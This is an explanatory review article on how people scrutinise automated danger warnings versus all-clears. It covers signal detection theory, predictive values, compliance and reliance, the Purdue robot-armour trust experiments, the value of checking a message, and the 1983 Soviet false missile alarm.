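# Risk perception in automated danger warnings: when people check a warning more carefully than an all-clear, and when less

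## What are danger warnings and all-clears, and how is scrutiny measured?

An automated warning system monitors something, such as the air in a kitchen or the traffic around an aircraft, and gives a person one of two messages. A danger warning means that a hazard is present, or advises the person to take protective action. An all-clear means that no hazard is present. It can be a green light or a line of text, but very often it is silence. The person then decides whether to believe the message. Researchers study how much scrutiny each message gets, meaning how much effort the person spends testing it before acting on it. In some experiments people scrutinize danger warnings more than all-clears, perhaps because the warnings feel riskier, but in others they don't. The results differ partly because of the errors that warning systems make.

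### Four outcomes and one threshold

A home smoke alarm is a familiar warning system that sounds when the smoke reading passes a set level. If there is a fire, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no fire, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct all-clear.

These errors are hard to get rid of because "cooking is almost a fire", as the engineer Amy Mensch put it in *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires but Still Beep* (2024), an account of tests at NIST, the US standards institute. The same problem affects other warning systems, and signal detection theory is the standard mathematical treatment of it. Douer and Meyer (2019) explain the theory for simple alerts in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Hazards produce a spread of readings, harmless events produce another spread that is usually lower, and the two overlap.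 The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is the system's sensitivity, written d′. The threshold is chosen separately, and lowering it catches more fires but also causes more false alarms from cooking. Only a better sensor or algorithm reduces both kinds of error at once.

Lowering an alert's threshold can replace misses with false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Angela Colcombe had student pilots steer a cursor while a traffic display warned them of aircraft on course to pass within three miles. Each condition included 80 aircraft. With a neutral threshold, the simple on-off alert produced 36 hits, 10 misses, 10 false alarms and 24 correct all-clears. With a lower threshold, in a second experiment, it produced 42 hits, 4 misses, 16 false alarms and 18 correct all-clears.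 The alert made 20 errors both times, but the lower threshold gave six fewer misses and six more false alarms.

Designers usually prefer that bargain, because they assume that a miss costs more than a false alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach and blame it for the large number of false alarms in almost all safety-related workplaces. Douer and Meyer give the formula for the best threshold when a person decides without an aid, and the same arithmetic serves for an alarm:

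β* = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

Here P is the share of cases with a hazard, and the four V terms are the values of a correct all-clear (TN), a false alarm (FP), a hit (TP) and a miss (FN). The result, β*, is the likelihood ratio at which the alarm should sound, meaning how many times as likely a reading must be with a hazard as without one. If 2% of cases are hazardous, the first factor is 49, which on its own would set a high threshold. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the second factor is 0.001 and β* falls to 0.049. The alarm should then sound even on a reading that is 20 times as likely without a hazard as with one.

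An earlier collision warning gives a driver more time to escape but is also more likely to be unnecessary, as Jones describes in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, a master's thesis on car collision warnings. An alert can be unnecessary even when the system works as designed. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) use "false alarm" only for random activations that the driver cannot make sense of, and "unnecessary alarm" for events that meet the algorithm's definition of a hazard but not the driver's. A smoke alarm set off by bacon is closer to an unnecessary alarm, since the cook knows why it is beeping. In the counts that follow, both kinds are false alarms.

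### What a message is worth when hazards are rare

Someone who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which the detection rate alone does not show. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of danger warnings that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of all-clears that are correct. For example, if 20 of 1,000 cases are hazardous, a system that detects 90% of the hazards and sounds wrongly in 10% of the safe cases gives 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so its PPV is about 16%. Of its 884 all-clears, 882 are correct, so its NPV is about 99.8%.

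| | Hazard present | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger warning | 18 hits | 98 false alarms | 116 |
| All-clear | 2 misses | 882 correct all-clears | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 18/116, or 15.5%, and the NPV is 882/884, or 99.8%. More than five in six warnings are false, while only one in 442 all-clears is wrong. This difference comes entirely from the rarity of the hazard, since the system errs at the same 10% rate on hazardous and safe cases.

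The danger warning is more informative than the all-clear, even though it is usually false. It raises the chance of a hazard almost eightfold, from 2% to 15.5%. A broken alarm that never sounded would have an NPV of 98% here, because 98% of the cases are safe anyway. The working system's all-clear improves on that by less than two percentage points.

Laboratory experiments can hide this effect. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, 46 of the 80 aircraft were real conflicts, so even the low-threshold alert had a PPV of 72%. If conflicts made up 2% of the traffic, the same alert would have a PPV of about 4%. Warnings in such experiments are therefore correct far more often than the warnings most people get at work or at home.

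The figure can be very low for fire alarms. According to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*, the brigade attended 47,500 automatic alarm calls in 2025, and it records fewer than 1% of such calls from non-residential buildings as fires. Between 7am and 8.30pm, it now does not attend these calls unless someone phones to confirm a fire, though homes, hospitals, schools and many other buildings are exempt. Across England, MHCLG's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (2026) counted 169,717 false alarms due to apparatus, nearly as many as the 177,219 fires of all kinds, however they were reported.

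A fire service can estimate a PPV from the calls it attends, but no one logs the hours in which an alarm was rightly silent, and misses come to light only after fires. UL Standards & Engagement, which maintains the US smoke alarm standard, cites research on home fires reported from 2018 to 2022. Smoke alarms failed to operate in 16% of the fires where they were present, and 35% of those failed alarms had missing or disconnected batteries. Setting a low threshold to prevent misses can also cause some, because, as NIST points out, people tend to disable alarms that repeatedly go off without a fire.

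### Compliance and reliance

People may trust an alarm when it sounds but not when it is silent, or the reverse, so Joachim Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two forms of dependence that researchers had tended to lump together. Compliance is acting on a danger warning as if the hazard were real, such as leaving the house when the smoke alarm sounds. Reliance is taking no action because the system gives an all-clear or stays silent, such as going to bed without checking the house for smoke.

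The distinction had appeared in an earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), in which students used an on-off warning to help them look for a visual signal. They partly adjusted to how valid the warning was, but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. Compliance, or acting on a warning, should depend on the PPV, while reliance, or relaxing after an all-clear, should depend on the NPV. Wickens and Colcombe therefore expected false alarms to reduce compliance (the "cry wolf" effect) and misses to reduce reliance.

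In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) stress that both terms refer only to observable behaviour, not to a state of mind. They also stress that reliance is often tacit, meaning that the person accepts that all is well without considering the matter. They cite people who reported high trust in a system and then chose to work by hand.

Measuring how a cue changes people's behaviour requires a baseline. Wiczorek and Meyer asked 80 students to pick out faulty products from pictures, first alone and then with a red cue ("Sort out") or a green one ("Pass"). They estimated how much evidence each student required before calling a product faulty. They defined compliance as how much the red cue lowered that requirement from the student's unaided level, and reliance as how much the green cue raised it. Without the unaided judgements, a student who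 would have rejected a product anyway would seem to be obeying the red cue.

Artificial intelligence researchers often use these words differently. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, "reliance" means accepting an AI system's advice of any kind, which Meyer calls dependence. Raees and Papangelis also object that researchers cannot tell from agreement alone how the advice influenced a person, or whether the person assessed it at all.

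### Three meanings of "risk"

The guess that danger warnings feel riskier confuses how alarming a message is with how dangerous it is to follow by mistake. If a smoke alarm goes off at night when there is no fire, people who follow it spend a few minutes outside in the cold. Silence from the same alarm signals safety, but people who trust it during a fire can die. The more alarming message can therefore be the safer one to follow by mistake.

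The risk of the situation as a whole is different again. A fire is more dangerous in a crowded old house with one staircase than in an empty garage, whether or not the alarm is sounding. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) make a related distinction, using a model of trust that management researchers developed for organisations. In that model, perceived risk is a person's sense of how likely and how bad a harmful outcome is, and it is part of their understanding of the situation. The risk a person accepts by trusting someone or something is a separate component called "risk-taking in relationship".

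Experiments can easily confuse the riskiness of the situation, the content of the message, and the loss from wrongly following it. Raising the stakes of a task makes the situation riskier whichever message people receive. Replacing a danger warning with an all-clear changes both the content of the message and the loss from wrongly following it, so if people then think harder, either change could be responsible. The value of checking, which is the average loss a person avoids by learning the truth before acting, depends partly on the loss from wrongly following the message but not on how alarming the message sounds.

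### Measuring scrutiny

Researchers cannot measure scrutiny directly, so they infer it from behaviour, most often from how long people take. Kohn and colleagues describe two common measures of time that researchers interpret in opposite ways. "Decision time" is how long a person takes to accept or reject a recommendation, and researchers treat a slow answer as a sign of doubt and weighing of options. "Response time" is how long a person takes to react to an event such as an alarm. Here researchers treat slowness as a sign of too much trust, because someone who has left everything to the machine is unprepared when the event occurs. Kohn and colleagues note that the evidence for this second interpretation is mixed.

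People may respond slowly for reasons other than careful checking. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots responded more slowly to conflicts when the steering task was harder, probably more because their hands and eyes were occupied than because they were thinking hard about the alert. Waiting can also be sensible, since the paths of two aircraft become easier to judge as they converge. A longer message may also take longer to read. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) measured response time from when the AI's explanation had fully appeared on the screen, and participants were still much slower with the most aggressively persuasive text. They might have been weighing the argument, still reading it, or puzzled by it, and response time alone can't distinguish between these.

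Scrutiny is harder to measure when the all-clear is silent, because there is no definite starting point from which to time a response, as there is with a danger warning. Researchers can only observe whether the person keeps looking at the underlying evidence while no warning sounds, and an experiment that records only response times will miss this.

Rechecking, which Kohn and colleagues call verification, is a more direct measure of scrutiny. The person opens the camera image or the raw data before accepting or rejecting the message. This measure works for both warnings and all-clears. But people recheck less when checking is harder, and some experimenters deliberately add a deterrent, such as a 30-second penalty for each check. A low rate of rechecking may therefore reflect either confidence in the message or the difficulty of checking it. Some evidence also suggests that people recheck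 more when they have too little else to do.

Overrides are easy to count, but they measure scrutiny less well than they appear to. A person may override the system because they disagree with it or prefer manual control, without checking the evidence. For example, someone could switch off every smoke alarm without looking for a fire. Eye tracking can detect checks that involve no button press by recording how often and how long a person looks at the area where the evidence appears. Kohn and colleagues recommend it, but caution that glances count only at moments when trust in the automation is at issue. Eye tracking also does not show whether the person took in what they looked at.

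Researchers usually measure workload, the mental effort a task demands, with questionnaires. These are cheap, and a single question has proved as accurate for workload as much longer surveys. But a questionnaire given mid-task interrupts the work, and one given at the end depends on memory. If a session mixed danger warnings with all-clears, a single rating afterwards cannot show which of them caused the effort. High workload is also not evidence of scrutiny, because busy people may accept whatever the system indicates when they lack the attention to check it.

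People's reports about themselves also differ from their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

The most convincing sign that people scrutinize messages carefully is that they accept correct ones more often than wrong ones. By that standard, slowness was weak evidence of scrutiny in the persuasive-explanations experiment. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but this difference was clearest among those who saw a prediction without an explanation. The group facing extreme persuasion took much longer, yet its decisions were no more accurate overall.

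## What did the robot reconnaissance experiments find?

Engineers at Purdue University ran online experiments in which people searched buildings with the help of a robot scout. Before each building, the robot either warned of danger and advised protective gear, or reported that the building was safe. In the largest experiment, published in 2020, people were more likely to respond slowly to the all-clear than to the warning. The engineers think people considered the all-clear more carefully because it was riskier to follow. Their data are stronger evidence for the difference in speed than for this explanation.

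### The armour task

The engineers recruited 221 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $1.50 each. After six practice buildings, each participant completed three missions of 15 buildings. At each building the robot reported whether it had detected gunmen and recommended heavy or light armour. The participant then chose which to wear, and the choice determined how long the search took:

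| | No gunmen inside | Gunmen inside |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |

Heavy armour slowed the search but always prevented injury. Someone who wrongly followed a recommendation to wear it wasted four seconds, but lost 20 seconds to an injury after wrongly following a recommendation to wear light armour.

The heavy-armour recommendation is a danger warning, and the light-armour recommendation is an all-clear. Participants had to respond to both, so the engineers could time both in the same way. They could not have done this if the all-clear had been silent.

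The two messages were also equally accurate. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time, with false alarms and misses equally likely, so the PPV and the NPV were both 70%. Participants did not know the error rate, but neither message would have proved less accurate over many buildings.

An earlier experiment with a similar task lacked this balance. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, assigned 160 people to work with one of several robots. The more able robots were always right, while the less able ones had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen but never raised a false alarm. Participants who worked this out had good reason to question the robot when it called a building safe and no reason to question its warnings. Mistakes also had much worse consequences than in the Purdue task, because anyone who met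 danger without protective gear had to start searching the whole town again. If people in such a task check all-clears more than warnings, the robot's pattern of errors could be the whole reason, an explanation that the Purdue design rules out.

The Purdue robots differed in transparency. The low-transparency robot gave only its report and recommendation. The medium-transparency robot added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had registered. The high-transparency robot also provided seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could inspect. Each participant worked with a different robot in each mission, in random order.

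### Inferring trust and workload from behaviour

The engineers wanted a robot that could estimate a person's trust and workload during a mission without stopping to ask. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which a hidden state changes from one step to the next and an observer sees only its effects. The hidden state here is the participant's trust and workload, each either low or high. The observable effects are whether the participant agrees with the robot and how long they take to respond.

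At each building, a participant's state can change depending on which armour the robot recommends, whether its previous recommendation was right, and how transparent it is. Suppose a participant has high trust and low workload, the previous recommendation was wrong, and the high-transparency robot now recommends light armour. The model has one probability that this person's trust will fall and another that their workload will rise. The new trust state determines how likely they are to accept the light armour, and the new workload state determines how long they are likely to take. Their next step starts from these new states. A move to high workload after light-armour advice therefore means a slow response to that same advice, not tiredness later in the mission.

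Before fitting the model, the engineers removed 25 people who had taken more than about 40 seconds on any response, suspecting that they were not paying attention. The remaining 196 participants made 8,820 decisions. The engineers pooled these decisions, assuming that one model could describe everyone, and searched for the probabilities that best fit the data.

In the fitted model, a participant with high trust agrees with the robot 97.9% of the time, and one with low trust disagrees 99.7% of the time, so "trust" here means almost the same thing as agreement. About 87% of participants began in the high-trust state. The engineers call agreement with either recommendation "compliance", which covers both compliance and reliance in Meyer's sense.

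Workload is harder to infer, because response times vary widely even for the same person doing the same task. Most responses are fairly quick, but a few are very slow, which gives the distribution a long tail. The engineers therefore modeled each response time as the sum of a time drawn from a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a random delay drawn from an exponential distribution with mean τ. This is called an "ex-Gaussian" distribution, and its mean is μ + τ.

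| Workload state | μ (seconds) | σ (seconds) | τ (seconds) | Mean response time, μ + τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.70 seconds |
| High | 0.72 | 0.27 | 2.25 | 2.97 seconds |

The states differ mostly in the slow tail, since τ is about five times as large under high workload. Some psychologists attribute the exponential part to deciding and the bell curve to everything else, such as pressing the button. That would fit the engineers' view that slow participants were thinking harder, but they acknowledge that this division is unproven.

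The two distributions overlap. A response faster than about 1.19 seconds is more likely to come from low workload, and a slower one from high workload. An observer using only that cutoff would misclassify about 15% of low-workload responses and 19% of high-workload ones. The model does better than the cutoff alone because it also uses the person's previous state and the robot's message.

### How people responded to the two recommendations

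Participants were more likely to enter or remain in high workload when the robot recommended light armour than when it recommended heavy armour. This was true in all 12 matched comparisons, which covered both starting states, every level of transparency, and both right and wrong previous recommendations.

Chance seems an unlikely explanation for such a consistent pattern, even though the 12 comparisons are not independent, because the same 196 people contributed to all of them. If the comparisons were independent and the recommendation made no difference, all 12 would go in this direction only once in 4,096 times.

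The engineers give no standard errors or confidence intervals for these probabilities, so the size of the difference is less certain than its direction. For each transparency level and recommendation, participants made roughly 1,030 decisions after a correct recommendation and 440 after a wrong one, with fewer for each starting state. Refitting the model to repeated random samples of the participants would have shown how much the estimates depended on who took part. Average response times in the two workload states differ by about 2.3 seconds, so a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of high workload would add only about 0.23 seconds to the average response.

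The trust results show the opposite pattern. Participants were more likely to enter or remain in high trust after heavy-armour advice, with probabilities above 91%. Since trust in this model is nearly the same as agreement, they accepted about nine in ten warnings, although only seven in ten were correct. The engineers call this over-trust and attribute it to caution, because participants would rather risk wasting four seconds than risk losing 20.

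But accepting a warning in this task need not involve much trust. Given the penalties and the robot's error rate, wearing heavy armour meant losing less time on average, whichever armour the robot recommended. A participant who ignored the robot and wore heavy armour at every building would agree with every warning and disagree with every all-clear. The model would then show their trust rising and falling with the robot's message, even though their opinion of the robot never changed. The trust result may therefore show mainly that people preferred heavy armour.

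In most conditions, the high-transparency robot was the most likely to move people from high to low trust, probably because the thermal images helped them notice its mistakes. It was also the most likely to keep their workload high. People took longer to decide with this robot, but they made their best decisions with it.

The engineers did not report whether people who took longer to consider advice to wear light armour accepted it more often when the building was safe than when the robot had missed a gunman. The low-transparency robot gave no evidence for its advice, so people who took time to consider it could only weigh the odds or guess.

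The team ran two more experiments, with 197 participants after exclusions, to test policies that varied the robot's transparency during a mission. The team compared total response times and penalties for whole missions, so these experiments do not retest the difference between the two recommendations.

### The earlier experiment

The laboratory had already used a version of the task with a much larger penalty for injury. Akash, Reid and Jain (2019), in *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, built their policies on data from 79 participants, who each completed three missions of 14 buildings. Protective gear increased the search time from about five seconds to 15, and an injury added a penalty of two minutes. To calculate the policies, they assumed that half of the buildings were dangerous and that the robot was wrong 20% of the time in both safe and dangerous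 buildings. They sorted response times into fast, medium and slow instead of fitting a continuous curve.

Akash and colleagues also called the no-danger recommendation the high-risk case, because a person who wrongly accepted it could be injured. The engineers had therefore chosen this classification before the larger experiment, rather than inventing it afterward to explain the slow responses. But they based it on the penalties, so it does not show how risky the advice felt to participants.

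The evidence on workload from this earlier work is mostly about transparency. In the companion paper describing the model, which has the same main title, Akash, Polson and colleagues (2019) conclude that high transparency is always likely to increase workload, and that greater transparency tends to raise trust when trust is low and reduce it when trust is high. Their summary does not compare workload after the two recommendations, so the evidence that people take longer over the all-clear comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

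In a follow-up with 81 participants, Akash and colleagues tested two policies for varying transparency. Both policies reduced response times and injuries, but neither significantly changed the number of correct decisions. If people suffered fewer injuries without making more correct decisions, they probably wore protective gear more often when they didn't need it, so they may have become more cautious without getting better at spotting the robot's errors. The response times are also hard to interpret because every participant completed the comparison mission first. Practice alone could have made them faster in the second and third missions.

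### Does risk explain the slower responses?

The 2020 model's inputs are the recommendation, the accuracy of the previous one, and the robot's transparency. None of these measures perceived risk. The engineers inferred from the penalties that light-armour advice was riskier, and used that risk to explain why people took longer to respond to it. Risk may well be the reason, but the penalty for an injury was the same throughout the experiment, so the engineers could not observe whether people responded faster to the same advice when following it was less dangerous.

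People may instead have been slower because the advice contradicted what they already wanted to do. Someone inclined towards heavy armour could accept a recommendation to wear it without much thought, but would have a reason to reconsider if advised to wear light armour. This is plausible because the engineers described their participants as conservative. The explanation would apply mainly to people with a mild preference, since someone determined to always wear heavy armour would have no more reason to hesitate over one recommendation than the other.

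The two explanations predict different behaviour outside the laboratory. Half of the buildings in the armour task were dangerous, so participants had good reason to expect danger. In a home or office, where hazards are rare, people usually expect to be safe, so a danger warning contradicts their expectations. If the delay occurs because a message contradicts expectations, people in those settings should take longer over the warning. If it occurs because of the harm a mistaken all-clear could cause, they should still take longer over the all-clear, provided they consider the message at all.

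A better experiment would ask participants to choose their armour provisionally before the robot advises them. If risk causes the delay, even people who have already chosen light armour should hesitate when the robot recommends it. If disagreement causes the delay, those people should accept light-armour advice quickly and hesitate over heavy-armour advice. Varying the injury penalty would be less informative, because a larger penalty makes light-armour advice riskier to follow and also makes people more inclined to choose heavy armour before they hear any advice.

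The thermal images may also have slowed responses to an all-clear. A participant could confirm that a building contained gunmen by finding them in one image, but might have to inspect all seven to confirm that it was empty. Checking an all-clear would then take longer even if both messages were equally risky to follow. This cannot explain the whole result, because people were also more likely to be slow after light-armour advice from the two robots that supplied no images. It could still have increased the difference for the high-transparency robot.

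All of these explanations assume that slow participants were thinking about the advice, but some may have been distracted. Participants could not predict which recommendation would come next, so distraction alone should affect responses to both recommendations about equally and cannot easily explain the difference between them.

A wrong previous recommendation also counts as "faulty" in the model whether the robot missed a gunman or raised a false alarm. But a participant who has just been ambushed after an all-clear has a particular reason to doubt the next all-clear, while one who has just worn heavy armour because of a false alarm has a reason to doubt the next warning. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance depends on separating these cases. Separate probabilities for the two errors would show whether people were slow over all-clears generally or mainly after an injury.

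A single model for everyone may also hide differences between people. Using the same kind of reconnaissance task, *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* (2020) grouped participants by how their trust changed and found that two models described them best, one for "Followers", who were inclined to trust automation, and one for "Preservers", who were not. The pattern in the pooled data may therefore be much stronger in one group than in the other. Comparing each person's response times to the two recommendations would show how many people slowed down for the all-clear.

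The 2020 model also assumes that trust and workload do not affect each other, although someone who distrusts a robot might work harder to check its advice. Akash's doctoral dissertation, *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, examined how the two interact. A later paper from the same laboratory, *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025), cites the dissertation as evidence that the connection is weak, so the assumption may not distort the estimates much. But the engineers analysed agreement and response time separately, so their results do not show whether people who paused over light-armour advice usually went on to accept or reject it.

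Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, did model trust and workload as influencing each other. Their participants supervised a simulated self-driving car and could take over at any time. The researchers inferred workload from where drivers looked instead of how quickly they responded, reasoning that watching the road more closely takes more mental effort. But because the car acted by itself and drivers did not have to decide whether to accept a warning or an all-clear, the results cannot show which message people check more.

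Jeevanandam and Jain measured perceived risk directly. They had 16 people use a driving simulator with a car that could drive itself, and paused the simulation at intersections to ask about trust, mental workload and the current risk of an accident. Participants rated each from 0 to 100. The researchers then fitted a separate model to each driver, with these equations for perceived risk (R) and workload (W):

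R(k+1) = a_R R(k) + b_R d(k) + c_R

W(k+1) = a_W W(k) + b_W d(k) + c_W

The variable k is the time in seconds, and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The a terms set how long each feeling persists, the b terms set how strongly a construction zone changes it, and the c terms set how it drifts over time. In the model, each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload, and uses the automation when trust or workload is above its threshold or perceived risk is below its threshold.

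The model fitted both the ratings and the behaviour of seven drivers well. Changes in perceived risk explained why two of them switched their use of automation, and changes in trust explained it for four, in one case together with workload. Among the nine drivers whose ratings the model fitted well, construction zones tended to increase both perceived risk and workload, as the engineers' explanation of the armour task would predict. But the model's equations don't let perceived risk affect workload. Each responds separately to the road, so the model cannot show whether drivers worked harder because they felt at risk or because a construction zone is harder to watch.

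## Which message is riskier to follow?

The Purdue engineers judged the all-clear riskier to follow because an injury delayed people more than unnecessary armour did. That comparison leaves out how often each message is wrong and what the person would have done anyway. A simple calculation that includes these factors supports the engineers' judgment for the armour task, but it also shows that a danger warning can be much riskier to follow than an all-clear when hazards are rare.

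### When protection is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have a model of this choice from the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a person who can pay a cost c for complete protection, such as gritting a road before ice forms. Without protection, the person loses L if the hazard arrives and nothing otherwise. If the chance of a hazard is p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so protection is cheaper when p is above c/L, the break-even probability.

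Richardson cites earlier estimates of c/L of 0.125 for winter road gritting and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, so a 10% chance of damaging weather would justify protecting an orchard but not gritting a road. Because users differ so much, *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) evaluates its ice predictions over a range of these ratios. Doctors reason similarly. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

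Once a person receives a message, p is the chance of a hazard given that message. It equals the PPV after a danger warning and 1 − NPV after an all-clear. Douer and Meyer make the same substitution in their formula for the best threshold. A person should need less evidence of their own to conclude that there is a hazard after a warning, and more after an all-clear.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the person can learn the truth before acting. Without a check, the best they can do is pay the lower of c and pL. With one, they pay for protection only when the hazard is real, which costs pc on average. The value of a perfect check is the difference:

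V = min(c, pL) − pc

Below break-even, the person would go unprotected without a check, so the check helps when it reveals a hazard, and its value is p(L − c). Above break-even, the person would protect themselves anyway, so the check helps when it shows there is no hazard, and its value is (1 − p)c. The value rises from zero when a hazard is impossible to a peak at break-even, then falls to zero when a hazard is certain. The peak is c(1 − c/L), which is less than c, so a five-second check is never worthwhile if full protection takes four seconds.

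A check is also worthless if it cannot change what the person does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), a paper about AI agents that act on stored information, gives a short proof of this, citing Howard (1966). Some results make an action look safer and others make it look more dangerous, but if the person will take that action regardless, these changes average out exactly.

### The armour task

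In the armour task, c was four seconds and L was 20, so break-even was 20%. The engineers did not calculate the value of checking, but it follows from these figures and the robot's 70% accuracy:

| | After "safe" | After "danger" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of gunmen (p) | 30% | 70% |
| Average loss in light armour (pL) | 6 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Loss in heavy armour (c) | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Average loss after a perfect check (pc) | 1.2 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
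| Value of checking (V) | 2.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

Both probabilities are above 20%, so heavy armour was the better choice after either message. The robot's all-clear would have been worth following only if the robot was right more than 80% of the time.

A check was worth more than twice as much after "safe" as after "danger". Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, attribute the slower responses to the risk of injury, but that is not quite why the check was worth more. A participant who chose well would already be planning to wear heavy armour, so a check after "safe" would prevent no injuries but would save four seconds in the 70% of cases where the building really is safe.

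The engineers' reasoning applies to participants who would follow the robot's advice if they didn't check. They would walk into an ambush after 30% of all-clears, and each time they would lose 16 seconds more than if they had worn heavy armour. Checking after "safe" therefore avoids an average loss of 4.8 seconds (0.3 × 16), while checking after "danger" still avoids 1.2. By this measure, the all-clear was four times as risky to follow as the warning.

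For comparison, average response times under high and low workload differed by about 2.3 seconds. If participants disliked thinking time as much as search time, a perfect check would have been worth that delay after "safe" but not after "danger". Slowing down for the all-clear could therefore have been sensible, but only if the extra time revealed something, which was unlikely with the low-transparency robot.

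The laboratory's earlier experiment, where c was about ten seconds, L was two minutes and the assumed error rate was 20%, gives the same ranking. A check was worth eight seconds after the all-clear and two after the warning. Protection was again the better choice after both messages. When that is the case, checking the all-clear is worth more because protection is more likely to be unnecessary after an all-clear than after a warning.

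### When hazards are rare

Now suppose that only 1% of cases are hazardous, and that a system correctly identifies 95% of the hazardous cases and 95% of the safe ones. Protection costs 10 and an unprotected hazard costs 500, so break-even is 2%. In 10,000 cases, the system gives these messages:

| | Danger warning | All-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 590 | 9,410 |
| Wrong messages | 495 false alarms | 5 misses |
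| Chance of a hazard (p) | 16.1% | 0.05% |
| Best action | Protect | Do nothing |
| Value of checking (V) | 8.4 | 0.26 |

A check is now worth about 32 times as much after a danger warning as after an all-clear. Checking all 590 warnings would avoid 495 needless protections and save 4,950. Checking all 9,410 all-clears would catch five hazards and save 490 on each, or 2,450 in total. If each check cost 1, checking the warnings would leave a net gain of 4,360, and checking the all-clears would leave a net loss of 6,960.

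When a person would otherwise follow both messages, as here, the expected loss per message is (1 − PPV) × c for following a warning and (1 − NPV) × (L − c) for following an all-clear. In this example, the all-clear becomes the riskier message to follow only if the loss from an unprotected hazard exceeds about 15,800, or 1,580 times the loss from taking protection. That could happen where a missed hazard can kill and protection means spending a few minutes outdoors.

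The value of checking a message falls much more steeply when the chance of a hazard is below break-even than when it is above, because c is small compared with L. The all-clear leaves that chance about two percentage points from break-even and the warning leaves it 14 points away, but choosing to check the all-clear because it is closer would be a mistake here.

All of these figures are long-run averages, and Richardson notes that the model assumes a user who cares only about the average. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) examines users who mainly want to avoid a disastrous total loss. In one example, with 30 days of forecasts, a hazard on one day in 30 on average, and a c/L of 0.1, the warning threshold with the lowest average loss produced false alarms on 8% of safe days. The best threshold for limiting losses in the worst months produced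 them on 23%.

The same concern makes checking an all-clear worth more than its average saving. In the rare-hazard example, checking a warning never saves more than 10, while checking an all-clear saves 490 about once in 1,900 times, an average of 0.26 per check. A person who could not survive a loss of 500, or who hates missing a threat for reasons beyond the loss itself, might reasonably give up more than 0.26 to check an all-clear.

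### The false missile alarm of 1983

In the model, acting on a danger warning does the same modest harm whether or not the hazard is real. That assumption fails badly for a nuclear attack warning. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. According to the duty officer's account in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", but radar operators told Petrov they had registered no missiles. He reported a malfunction, and knew he had been right when nothing had happened 23 minutes later. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that high clouds had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

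If Soviet leaders had retaliated against an attack that had not happened, they would have started a nuclear war. Acting on a false alarm could therefore have done as much harm as missing a real attack. Let F be the loss from acting on a false warning and B the loss that acting prevents when the warning is true. Acting is then better on average when p is above F/(F + B). In the ordinary model, F is c and B is L − c, so the threshold is again c/L.

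Retaliation also protects a country much less than armour protects a searcher. Suppose, for illustration, that retaliating by mistake would be as bad as suffering an attack, and that retaliating against a real attack would prevent a tenth of the loss. Retaliating would then be justified only if the chance of a real attack were above 10/11, or about 91%. Petrov told the BBC thirty years later that the odds had been 50-50. Under these assumptions, that chance would have been far too low to justify retaliating. For anyone who would otherwise have obeyed the warning, a check would have avoided an expected loss half as large as the loss from an attack.

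Petrov could not launch missiles, however, and officers at several higher levels would also have assessed the alarm. Soviet leaders would probably have waited for explosions on their own territory before retaliating. Chatham House describes a more limited danger, that the alarm could have led to a preliminary command preparing the chain of command for a launch order. Wrongly confirming the attack therefore carried an unknown and perhaps small chance of causing a war, which is still far more serious than wasting four seconds.

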